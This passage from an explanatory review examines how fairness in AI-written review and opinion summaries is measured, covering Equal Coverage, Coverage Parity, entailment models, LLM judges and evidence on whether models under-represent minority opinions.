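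This detects a system that always favours praise or always favours complaints. But like an average of SPD scores, it misses a system that favours whichever side is larger. Suppose a model writes Summary A for the kettle. It then summarises reviews of a toaster from six unhappy buyers and two happy ones in four complaints, each supported by three reviews. The kettle's six positive reviews are on average 0.125 above the overall coverage, and the toaster's two positive reviews are 0.375 below it. These differences cancel when added across the reviews, as do those for the negative reviews, so the model gets a perfect Coverage Parity of zero.

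Opposite errors also cancelled out in the tests. Of the thirteen models, Llama2-70b, released by Meta in 2023, had the best Coverage Parity on Amazon reviews, at 0.008. But it under-covered positive reviews by 0.034 when most reviews were negative, and negative reviews by 0.049 when most were positive. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of sets dominated by each sentiment, because otherwise the most common kind of set could decide which sentiment appeared to be favoured. This balance also helps a preference for majorities to cancel out, so smoothing is easier to see in the results they publish for each kind of set. A simple alternative is to subtract the minority's coverage from the majority's for each product, then average the differences. The difference would be +0.5 for both the kettle and the toaster.

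### Do people agree with these measures?

Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with human judgement on 25 sets of Amazon reviews, each with a summary by GPT-3.5. They used only sets in which every review was positive or negative, and picked cases where Equal Coverage and proportional representation gave different results for the summary. Three crowdworkers rated each summary as leaning negative, fair or leaning positive. Their ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8.

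Testing two measures on cases where they disagree is an efficient way to compare them, but 25 cases is a small sample. Li and colleagues report a significant difference (*p* < 0.05) from a bootstrap test, which repeatedly redraws cases from the sample. A two-sided sign test on the 17-to-8 split gives a *p* of about 0.11. The true rate at which crowdworkers side with Equal Coverage in such cases could be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

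The instructions matter more than the sample size because they defined fairness for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had to list the distinct positive and negative opinions, with help from a list that GPT-3.5 had extracted, and work out what percentage of each the summary mentioned. If it mentioned a higher percentage of the positive opinions, they had to rate it as leaning positive. A crowdworker who thought that a large majority deserved most of the summary couldn't express that view.

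The rule counts distinct opinions, whereas Equal Coverage counts the reviewers behind them, so the result wasn't guaranteed. Suppose the four compliments in Summary A are the only ones that the kettle's buyers made. Summary C mentions two of the four compliments (50%) and both complaints (100%), so a crowdworker following the rule would rate it as leaning negative. Equal Coverage gives it a perfect score in the original case. The 17 cases show that Equal Coverage came closer to the counting rule than its rival did. Li and colleagues accordingly claim only that their measure fits their own definition of fairness better.

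They also used the BARTScore version of proportional shares to represent the proportional standard, and this version may return a nearly even split whatever the summary contains. A poor result for it could therefore reflect how it estimates shares and not the standard itself. On individual Amazon summaries, Equal Coverage and this version are almost uncorrelated for all four models compared, so the verdict on a summary depends almost entirely on which measure a researcher picks.

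To test Coverage Parity, the researchers drew 5,000 random groups of cases and checked which sentiment was over-represented according to each measure. Coverage Parity matched the crowdworkers' judgment in 95% of the groups, and Second-Order Fairness, the score from Zhang and colleagues, matched it in 5%. This is much weaker evidence than the number of groups suggests, because the crowdworkers' judgments all come from the same 25 cases. If Coverage Parity and the crowdworkers agree on which sentiment is over-represented across those 25 cases, they will also agree on most groups drawn from them.

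Li and colleagues also ran a check with language models instead of people. They asked five models for an ordinary summary and then for a fair one, without explaining what fair meant, to see whether Equal Coverage or proportional representation improved more. They interpreted the results as favouring Equal Coverage for most of the models. Across the five models and five datasets, however, Equal Coverage improved more in 12 of the 25 comparisons and proportional representation in 13.

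None of this shows what readers would consider fair without being given a rule. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) had already argued that research on fair summaries considered the people who write posts but ignored the people who read the summaries. The 2025 paper on training models to score better on Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity uses the same percentage rule in its human evaluation, so it doesn't show what readers would consider fair either.

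### Can the entailment model read reviews?

Every number above depends on the assumption that the entailment model makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, trained on MNLI, a general collection of human-labelled sentence pairs. They didn't calibrate it on reviews, meaning they didn't check whether reviews given a probability of 0.7 support the statement 70% of the time. They say they knew of no suitable dataset of reviews, but Malon's judgements about the same kind of Amazon review had been available since 2023.

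Malon tested the same kind of model on them. It reached a balanced accuracy of 80%, the best of the methods compared. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported pairs, so guessing would give 50%. But the best cut-off was a probability of just 0.04, so the model may give a probability of only 0.05 to a review that people would say supports a statement. People accept loose support, for example taking a delighted review as backing for "definitely recommended", while the model had learned a stricter form of inference.

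A low cut-off does no harm if a researcher uses it to count each pair as either supported or unsupported. Equal Coverage instead averages the raw probabilities, so a supported pair at 0.95 counts nineteen times as much as a supported pair at 0.05. For example, the model might give 0.9 to "boils in no time" as support for the kettle being fast, but only 0.1 to "water all over my counter" as support for a leak, and score the other statements similarly. Summary C would then score 0.1 instead of zero and appear to favour the happy buyers, only because the model gives lower probabilities to complaints told as stories than to praise in stock phrases. Nobody has measured whether the model's errors differ between positive and negative reviews in this way, but Malon's judgements could be used to do so.

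Li and colleagues repeated their calculations with two other entailment models. On Amazon reviews, the three models gave similar rankings of the summarising systems, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 for Equal Coverage and 0.73 to 0.94 for Coverage Parity. On a set of political tweets, the Coverage Parity ranking from RoBERTa had almost no correlation with the other two (−0.13 and 0.01). The agreement on reviews is somewhat reassuring, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

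The way the program combines chunks can also distort the results. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to AI search answers and the web pages they cite, without new human checks. In answers from GPT-4o mini with web search, scoring each page by its best-matching chunk made short pages appear under-covered by 14.8 percentage points. Averaging over a page's chunks instead turned that deficit into a surplus of 1.8 points. Taking the best chunk favours long pages because they have more chances to contain a matching passage. Amazon reviews average about 40 words and mostly fit into one chunk, so the problem should be smaller there than with long film reviews.

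A more direct test is to write summaries whose content is already known. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) did this with political opinion articles in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. Annotators marked the main points, and the researchers built 370 summaries that contained some of these points and often false ones too. They then checked how well automatic scores tracked the true proportions. SummaC, an entailment-based method that Malon had also used, had almost no correlation with the share of main points included (0.03) or with the share of a summary's points that were genuine (−0.02). AlignScore, a newer model trained to check factual consistency, had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of genuine points, so replacing the entailment model might improve Equal Coverage considerably. Prompting a language model to grade the summary gave the best correlation with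 the share of main points included (0.71).

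## Can a language model judge whether a summary keeps the disagreement?

The grading method that did best in the test by Ri and colleagues was an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. A judge can use wording that the counting measures ignore, such as the "most" in Summary D or a sentence like "opinions on size vary". But it may overlook a missing complaint, just as the model that wrote the summary did.

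### Why not compare the summary with a good one?

The older approach is to score a summary by its similarity to a reference summary, usually written by a person. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that the two texts share, while BERTScore and BARTScore compare meaning. On all three, a summary gets no credit for keeping a disagreement that the reference leaves out. Suppose the reference for the kettle is "Buyers love this fast, good-looking kettle." Summary A could match all of it. Summary B mentions the leak, which matches nothing in the reference, so B would probably score lower.

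Aghaebe and colleagues have this problem with film reviews. Their films have an average of 94 reviews each, and the reference summary is the Rotten Tomatoes critics' consensus, which averages 23 words. For *The Words*, a drama about plagiarism, the consensus calls the film "dramatically inert" and concedes only that its stars are talented. GPT-5's summary added that the film's look and score received some praise, which is useful information about a minority view but doesn't appear in the reference.

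Average BERTScores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.87 across 19 combinations of model and method. GPT-5 scored 0.84 and Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.83 with the same prompt, even though the small model produced fragments of program code instead of a summary for *The Words*. BARTScore varied more, but it was higher for summaries that the LLM judge rated about 2 or 3 out of 10 for showing disagreement than for others that the judge rated 5 to 7. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) reports a similarly narrow range for hotel reviews, with BERTScores between 88 and 90 out of 100 for most systems.

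These scores can also miss a reversed opinion. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translations, found that BERTScore doesn't adequately penalise replacing one word with its opposite. *This is not correct!* (2023) describes an earlier test in which BERT-based scores stayed high when one sentence negated the other. A summary that calls the kettle's lid sturdy could therefore score almost as well as one that calls it flimsy.

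Similarity to a reference picks up large differences in quality, but small ones are harder to detect this way. In *OpinSummEval* (2023), ROUGE tracked human ratings of opinion summaries poorly, but the version of BERTScore that measures how much of the reference a summary matches did better than the other versions. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) estimate that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement is near zero when two systems' scores differ by as little as they usually do in practice.

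An evaluation that doesn't use a reference summary can still penalise a summary for reporting a minority opinion. In *LFOSum*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) check each generated sentence against the reviews. They find the most frequent non-neutral sentiment about each aspect, and count a sentence about that aspect as factually correct if it has the same sentiment. If two kettle buyers praised the lid and one said it broke, the true statement that a lid broke would count as an error.

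### A judge with five criteria

Aghaebe and colleagues wrote a rubric specifically for disagreement. Their judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which they prompt using a method called G-Eval. It receives a film's reviews and one summary, and works through three steps in a single response:

1. It extracts 8 to 20 distinct opinions from the reviews. For each one it records the aspect, polarity, intensity, a short reason taken from the reviews, and the prevalence: minority, split, majority or unclear.
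2. It marks each opinion as covered accurately, covered but distorted, or missing. It also lists any opinions in the summary that the reviews don't support.
3. It gives the summary a whole number from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | What the judge decides | What it should catch in the kettle summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion coverage | Whether the important opinions are there, especially contested ones | A omits the leak and the lid; B and D omit the lid |
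| Polarity fidelity | Whether positive, negative and mixed opinions keep their direction and strength | C, if other buyers had praised the lid, because it makes a mixed verdict look negative |
| Contrast preservation | Whether the summary makes clear that reviewers disagree | C again in that case; A, which has no negative side at all |
| Prevalence calibration | Whether the summary implies a false consensus or exaggerates a minority | A suggests that everyone was happy; D turns one leak into "a few" |
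| Groundedness | Whether the reviews support every claim | Possibly D's "a few"; A should get full marks |

Unlike any of the counting or coverage measures, the rubric covers every kind of failure in the kettle example. The judge may still apply it unreliably, and the design has some weak points.

First, the judge's list of opinions may be incomplete. If the judge reduces 94 reviews to at most 20 opinions, it may leave out a rare complaint, and the summary's score then doesn't drop for leaving it out too. The prompt also tells the judge to focus on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. It asks about "important" opinions, and a judge could reasonably decide that one broken lid among eight kettles isn't important.

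The second is that no formula connects the labels to the scores. The judge could mark five opinions as missing and still give 8 for coverage. In 15 of the 19 combinations, the average scores for coverage and polarity fidelity differ by 0.15 points or less. Some similarity is natural, because a summary can't preserve the polarity of an opinion that it omits, but the scores may also reflect a single overall rating of the summary. The contrast score does differ, averaging 2.0 to 2.8 for the summaries made by a question-and-answer method, while coverage averaged 4.3 to 5.3.

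The contrast score may not measure disagreement between reviewers. Belief merging, one of the methods tested, fixes a verdict for each aspect before the model writes the summary. With this method, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 6.4 for contrast. Yet its published summary of *The Words* praises the performances and visuals and criticises the plot, script and pacing, without saying that critics disagreed about any of them. The judge may be giving credit for contrasts between aspects, such as "good visuals, weak plot", which every critic could agree on.

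Aghaebe and colleagues checked the judge by reading summaries of 50 of their 914 films themselves, and they report that their impressions closely matched the scores. They chose films for which the judge's scores for different summaries clearly diverged, and some of the low-scoring outputs were incomplete or weren't summaries at all. Agreement on such cases shows that the judge can recognise a failed output, but it is weak evidence that a summary with a contrast score of 6.8 is better than one with a score of 6.6. Aghaebe and colleagues describe the exercise as a qualitative sanity check and don't report how often they agreed with the judge.

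### Can a judge notice what is missing?

The most direct evidence on omissions comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one complete and correct note and one containing a single error. To create the error, the researchers deleted a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. The LLM judges also received the transcript of the consultation, which corresponds to the reviews in opinion summarisation.

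The researchers measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on deletions. A G-Eval judge scored 0.89 on added or altered content and 0.57 on deletions. Deletions are harder to detect because they leave no statement in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript. Rewording the prompt and averaging eight answers didn't solve the problem.

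Listing the facts in the transcript first, then deciding whether the note contained each one, raised the score on deletions to 0.79. On the same set of pairs, the best of the eight designs scored 0.53 to 0.65 in different runs. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for a single score raised the result only from 0.57 to 0.63. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the total gain to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts.

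The rubric for film reviews usefully includes both a list of opinions and a separate verdict on each, but the published results use the open score from 0 to 10. Researchers could instead calculate coverage as the percentage of listed opinions that the judge marked as covered. They could also do this for minority opinions alone, since the judge has already labelled each opinion's prevalence. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that measuring how many rare but genuinely held views a text includes can reveal omissions that an overall score hides.

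Fox and colleagues recommend two listing methods, the more sensitive of which flagged 37% of notes with a deletion and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. That could help in comparing two systems over thousands of summaries, but it is too weak to certify a single summary. Their company, Composo, runs language-model judges commercially, so the poor results for ordinary judges include its own. Film summaries are much shorter than clinical notes, so a gap may be easier to notice, but this has not been tested for the five-criterion judge.

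### Asking people whether a summary represents them

Another way to check a judge is to compare it with the people whose opinions are being summarised. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does this on a large scale with the DeliberationBank collection. The researchers asked people in the United States ten questions on topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, and collected 300 written opinions per question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

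Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question, rated a summary from 1 to 5, and compared it with a second summary. They judged how well it reflected their view (representativeness), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers gave language models the same questions, opinions and summaries, and asked them to supply the ratings.

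Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' correlations with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, and the better models reached about 0.30 to 0.35 on representativeness. Adding examples helped a little. With five, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness but only 0.12 on informativeness.

Other studies report much better agreement between LLM judges and humans. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), an LLM judge's coverage scores had a correlation of up to 0.77 with human scores, compared with 0.40 for BERTScore. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71.

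The difference probably comes from what the judges had to do. In those two studies, they estimated how much of the known content a text covered. In DeliberationBank, they predicted how satisfied a stranger would be, given one piece of that person's writing. The human scores were also steadier in the other two studies because the researchers averaged several people's ratings of each item. Each DeliberationBank rating comes from one person, so nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would agree, or how high even a perfect judge could score. The low correlations are a strong reason not to use a model's ratings in place of individual readers' ratings, but a weaker reason not to use a model to check whether a particular opinion appears in a summary.

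### The trained judge

The DeliberationBank researchers also trained a judge, DeliberationJudge, starting from DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. DeliberationJudge takes the question, one person's opinion and one summary, and gives four scores between 0 and 1, one for each thing that people rated. The researchers trained it to match the human ratings using 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of human judgements. To score a summary of 300 opinions, they run it 300 times, once for each opinion, and average the results. One run takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with more than 8 seconds for most of the LLM judges.

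To combine ratings with comparisons, the researchers extended the five-point scale to run from −1 to 7, then converted it to a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 1 therefore becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. Even a difference of 0.04 between two groups of people is about a third of a point on the original scale.

On the 900 remaining sets, the trained judge's scores had an overall correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with roughly 0.20 for the best ordinary LLM judge. On representativeness alone, the trained judge's correlation was 0.50, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. It can't reliably predict whether a summary satisfied a particular person, but averages over hundreds of people can still be informative because unrelated errors largely cancel out.

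The judge's errors don't cancel out if they differ between groups. Suppose the judge gives low scores to unusually worded opinions whatever the summary contains. Minority opinions would then appear badly represented even in a summary that quoted them in full. The researchers report lower scores for minority opinions, and this bias in the judge is the main alternative explanation to rule out.

The judge's test scores may also be inflated. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers divided the judgements at random, so nearly every summary in the test set also appears in the training set with other people's ratings. The judge could do fairly well by learning which summaries people tend to like. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. (These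 are rank correlations, which are slightly lower than the 0.50 above.) On kettle or film reviews, the correlations would probably be closer to the lower figures.

Its ranking of the five summarising models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking on representativeness. With only five models, that could easily be chance. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a *p* of 0.28 for a correlation of the same size between human and automatic rankings.

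The wording of the question can also lead a minority to rate a proportional summary lower than the majority does. Someone whose kettle leaked may feel that Summary B doesn't reflect their view because three of its four statements are compliments, even though B gives unhappy buyers exactly their share. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this in a different benchmark by changing the judge's prompt. The original prompt had the judge estimate whether a user would feel that the whole response represented their view, while the new one has it check whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches that view. B would do badly with the old prompt and well with the new one, but neither tests whether B gives each view the right share.

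### Tests to run before trusting a judge

A good first test is to delete an opinion from a summary and check whether the coverage score falls. For example, if the summary is "Six of eight buyers liked it for its speed and looks; one reported a leak and one a broken lid", deleting the mention of the broken lid should lower the score. If the score falls when only the looks are deleted but not when only the lid is, the judge is rewarding popular opinions. Rewording the summary without changing its content should leave the score roughly the same. The size of these changes also helps interpret differences between systems, because a gap of 0.2 matters little if deleting a whole complaint moves the score by only 0.1.

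Ri and colleagues' summaries with known content are a good model for such a test, although each presents only one political side and so contains no disagreement to lose. Their results also suggest that a judge should be tested in the way it will be used. BERTScore correlated less strongly with the true share of main points (0.53) than the judge did. But when Ri and colleagues used the scores to pick the fuller of two summaries, BERTScore was right in 82% of pairs and the judge in 74%, possibly because the judge's five-point scale produced too many ties.

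We can test whether a judge scores prevalence correctly by keeping the summary fixed and changing the reviews. "Most buyers liked the kettle and a few reported leaks" is accurate when 13 of 16 buyers are happy and three report leaks. If three are happy and 13 report leaks, the reviews still contain both opinions, so the coverage score should hardly change, but the prevalence score should fall sharply. If it doesn't, the judge is rewarding phrases such as "most" and "a few" without checking them against the reviews.

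Contrast should be tested separately. When buyers contradict each other about a kettle's lid, the judge should rate "buyers disagreed about the lid" higher than "the lid is weak". When all the buyers agree that the kettle is fast and the lid is weak, the judge shouldn't give a summary a high mark for contrast just because it contains the word "but".

Researchers should also repeat these tests with several judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges ranked summarising models in broadly similar ways, but showed only fair to moderate agreement on which of two summaries was better (kappa 0.29 to 0.52). One judge's verdict on one film is therefore unreliable, and similar rankings could still reflect a shared bias. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of AI-written consensus statements, took sensible precautions. Its two judges hadn't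 written any of the statements, they compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same.

Comparing an LLM judge with people requires more than one person per item. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) had two annotators check an LLM judge of meeting summaries fact by fact. On completeness, the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But when the annotators agreed with each other and not with the judge, the judge was too lenient in 18 cases, making summaries look more complete than they were, and too strict in two.

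Averaging several people's ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on descriptions of computer code, found that combining the ratings into one label often made the judges appear to match or beat people on items where the people disagreed. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for items on which people were united and those on which they were divided. People will often disagree about whether a summary treats a minority fairly.

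## Do language models represent minority opinions less than majority ones?

The evidence on whether language models under-represent minority opinions is mixed. When models summarise comments on public policy, they seem to represent unusual opinions slightly less well than common ones. When older models summarised Amazon reviews, they tended to favour whichever side was larger, but most of them also favoured complaints, so unhappy customers usually lost little representation when they were the minority. Some researchers nevertheless treat the question as settled. For example, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper on public consultations, states that summaries by language models often under-represent minority viewpoints.

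### Who counts as the minority?

The most direct test comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study that produced the DeliberationBank collection. Its researchers gathered 1,000 new answers to each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact on the United States, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. Language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised all 1,000 answers to a question at once. The trained judge then estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each respondent would say the summary reflected their view.

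The researchers defined the minority in two ways. The first definition included only respondents who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. This self-described minority scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI.

The other definition looks for unusual text, regardless of what people think of themselves. A program turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then measured how isolated it was from the 20 answers closest to it. The most isolated tenth counted as the minority. These outliers scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked a group of the same size at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. They repeated the outlier test on all ten DeliberationBank questions, with 300 answers each, and found an average gap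 of 0.036.

The two methods pick out almost entirely different people. Their overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either), was 0.09 on tariffs and 0.10 on AI. The researchers also report the overlap as 0.018 and 0.026, which only makes sense as a share of all the answers. On that reading, about 18 of the 1,000 tariff respondents belonged to both minorities and about 200 to at least one. Since 108 were outliers, about 110 must have described their own view as unusual. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 12 people by chance, so 18 is a very small overlap. For AI, the two groups shared 26 people, against about 20 expected by chance.

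Respondents hadn't seen each other's answers, so they could only guess how common their opinion was. In the published examples, one person who said they were in a minority wrote that they weren't sure whether the tariffs would help or hurt and that more data was needed, which many other people also wrote. Among the outliers, one person welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha, but neither thought they were in a minority.

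Neither definition matches the minority in the kettle example, where two of the eight buyers are on the less popular side. On tariffs, the researchers grouped people by whether their views were positive, negative or neutral, and counted the most unusual tenth of each group as outliers. The outliers have the same mix of views as everyone else, so most of them are on the larger side. Their lower scores show that a summary is less likely to include an unusual reason for a view, whichever view it is, but can't show that the models neglected the smaller side.

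Leaving out an unusual reason doesn't always smooth over disagreement. A summary of 1,000 answers about AI can omit a mention of kombucha without hiding any disagreement. Omitting the argument about race would make the case for tariffs look narrower than it was, but readers would still learn that some people support tariffs.

### How large are the gaps, and are they real?

On the five-point scale that people used, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.64 of a point, as if most people rated a summary 3.8 and the minority rated it 3.2. The average outlier gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point. The best and worst of the 18 models in the study differed by 0.07 in overall score. For someone who thinks their view of tariffs is unusual, the disadvantage can be about as large as the difference between GPT-5 Mini and a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

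However, these ratings are predicted by a small model trained on a few thousand judgements, and that model may be biased against unusual wording. The outlier method selects the kind of answers that would have been rare in the model's training data. The random control can't rule out this bias, because randomly chosen answers are no more unusual than the rest.

Across the ten questions, the outlier gap stayed between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. The researchers take this consistency as a sign of a universal bias in how models summarise. A fault in the judge would also produce a similar gap for every model, because the same judge scored the same answers each time.

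The researchers could settle this with the 4,500 sets of human ratings they already have. They could use the outlier program to find the tenth of raters whose own opinions are most unusual, then use those people's ratings instead of the judge's predictions. With about 450 people in that group, a real difference of 0.3 points should be easy to detect.

Even if the gap were confirmed, it would be weak evidence about how models summarise reviews of films or kettles. The question about AI asks people to describe their own lives, so the answers don't fall into opposing sides. People do disagree about tariffs, but along political lines, and their reasons may matter more than they do in a product review. A model summarising 1,000 policy comments must also leave out far more than one summarising eight short reviews.

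### When the minority is a stance

The tariff respondents had also stated their position, so the researchers could have compared the larger side with the smaller one directly, but they left evaluation by stance to future work. Huang and colleagues came closer to this comparison in their 2023 study of opinion diversity, which used tweets about the Covid pandemic.

The researchers took 178 clusters of about 20 tweets each, on three subjects: face masks, stay-at-home orders and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Eight programs, including ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and BART, summarised every cluster. A classifier labelled each tweet and each summary sentence as supporting, opposing or neutral. The researchers then compared which stances appeared in the tweets with which appeared in the summary. They ignored how often each stance occurred, so a single opposing sentence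 was enough to represent the opponents.

The score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of the summary's stances that also occur in the tweets) and recall (the share of the tweets' stances that the summary includes). If the tweets contain support and opposition but the summary contains only support, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the F1 is 0.67.

| Program | Stay-at-home orders | CDC | Face masks |
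|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Lowest of the eight | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

All eight programs did fairly well on stay-at-home orders, the only subject with no clear minority stance. Their scores varied more on the other two subjects, and some programs did very badly on masks. Huang and colleagues conclude that covering every stance is easier when there is no obvious minority. That is a reasonable reading, but the three subjects also differ in other ways. For example, the classifier for the CDC tweets was trained on tweets about Anthony Fauci and was right only 77% of the time on those.

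ChatGPT's drop on masks may come at least partly from stances that the classifier found in the summary but not in the tweets, rather than from omissions. An F1 of 0.67 can also mean that the tweets contained only support and the summary added opposition. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT was relatively strong on recall while BART had the best precision.

They also measured how closely each summary resembled the tweets overall. A program that copies tweets containing typical words had the highest resemblance on all three subjects but scored only 0.37 for diversity on masks, so a summary can closely resemble its sources on average and still leave out a side.

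### In product reviews, sentiment matters as well as numbers

Li and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of how models represent majority and minority opinions in reviews. They had thirteen models each summarise 300 sets of eight Amazon reviews, with each of three sentiments dominating a third of the sets. The models all date from 2023 or 2024 and have since been superseded, so the results are best treated as a record of how older models behaved.

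For six of the models, the researchers published separate results for mostly negative and mostly positive sets of reviews. The figures below show how much better or worse the summaries covered each group than they covered the average review of the same product. The majority's lead is the majority's figure minus the minority's, and isn't reported in the paper.

| Model | Negative majority | Positive minority | Majority's lead | Positive majority | Negative minority | Majority's lead |
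|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.040 | −0.067 | 0.107 | −0.003 | +0.019 | −0.022 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.023 | −0.034 | 0.057 | +0.012 | −0.049 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.041 | −0.077 | 0.118 | +0.005 | −0.011 | 0.016 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.028 | −0.047 | 0.075 | +0.008 | −0.010 | 0.018 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.042 | −0.076 | 0.118 | +0.004 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.038 | −0.065 | 0.103 | +0.014 | −0.029 | 0.043 |

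The models covered the majority opinion better than the minority one in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was GPT-3.5 on mostly positive sets, where it covered the few negative reviews better than the many positive ones. In five of the six models, a positive minority lost more coverage than a negative minority did, usually several times more. In Llama 2 70B, the negative minority lost slightly more.

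Comparing the two leads separates the effect of numbers from the effect of sentiment. The leads would be the same if only numbers mattered, as they nearly are for Llama 2 70B, and equal in size with opposite signs if only sentiment mattered. Their average therefore estimates the advantage of being in the majority, and half their difference estimates the advantage of being negative.

For GPT-3.5, being in the majority gave a review an advantage of about 0.04 and being negative gave it about 0.06, so a review's sentiment mattered more than how many others agreed with it. The two advantages were nearly equal for Gemma 2 27B, at 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, and being in the majority mattered more for the other four models. All six models showed a majority bias of between 0.04 and 0.07, but for most of them the bias towards negative reviews nearly cancelled it out when the minority was negative.

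In practice, GPT-3.5 would probably have mentioned the kettle's leak or its broken lid. It would have been more likely to leave out the minority opinion if most buyers had hated the product and a few had been happy with it.

The preference for negative reviews also appears in the results for all 300 sets. All thirteen models over-represented negative sentiment the most, and eleven under-represented positive sentiment the most. The entailment model behind these figures might give higher probabilities to complaints than to praise, which would create a false preference. But Li and colleagues also tested COOP, an opinion summariser from 2021, and its summaries strongly favoured positive reviews. The measure can therefore detect a preference in either direction, so the entailment model is less likely to be the whole explanation.

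The preference may arise because negative reviews often contain some praise. In the chair example from Zhang and colleagues, the buyer who complained about the smell also wrote that the chair "looks nice". A summary that praises the chair's looks would count as covering that review, whereas a satisfied buyer's review is less likely to support a complaint. Nobody has tested this explanation on Li and colleagues' data.

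Some standards of fairness also allow a majority lead. Summary B gives the kettle's happy buyers exactly their proportional share, yet its coverage of them is 0.25 higher than its coverage of the unhappy ones, more than twice the largest lead in the table. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because the kettle figures assume a perfect entailment model. Still, someone who prefers proportional shares could conclude from the mostly positive sets that the models gave the unhappy minority too much space.

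#### Does playing down praise matter?

Underrepresenting minority opinions may matter to sellers and to shoppers who read only the summary. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, found that negative summaries have a stronger influence than positive ones. Its researchers warn that too much emphasis on particular complaints could decide whether a shopper keeps considering a product. Omitting praise for a badly reviewed product could therefore do more harm than omitting a complaint about a well-reviewed one, unless the complaint is about safety.

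In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) conclude that the four small or older models they tested tend to play down positive sentiment, but their figures are open to the opposite reading. The models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, one at a time, and GPT-4o mini then labelled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Changes from negative to neutral were rarer, at 3% to 4% for the three and 7% for Phi-3 Mini.

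Those percentages are shares of all 1,000 reviews, so they depend on how many reviews were positive. GPT-3.5 softened praise in 7.4% of the reviews and complaints in 3.9%. If the sample had more than about 1.9 positive reviews for every negative one, GPT-3.5 softened a larger proportion of the complaints than of the praise. For the other models, the threshold is between 1.7 and 3.1. Positive reviews usually outnumber negative ones on Amazon by more than that, so the models may well have softened a larger proportion of the complaints.

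The result is still relevant to smoothing because it shows that a model can make opinions milder even when it has only one review to summarise, and so no other reviewers to favour. If it did the same to both sides of a dispute, the summary would mention every reviewer and still understate the disagreement.

Researchers need to run Li and colleagues' test on more recent models. The January 2026 film study by Aghaebe and colleagues includes GPT-5 but scores coverage of minority and majority opinions together. Their collection would suit the test well, since they found 366 films with an aspect on which more than half of the critics disagreed.

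### Do people write fairer summaries?

If people also leave out minority opinions when they summarise reviews, models may have learned to do so from them. Zhang and colleagues compared people and models in 2023, as part of their tests on the PerspectiveSumm benchmark.

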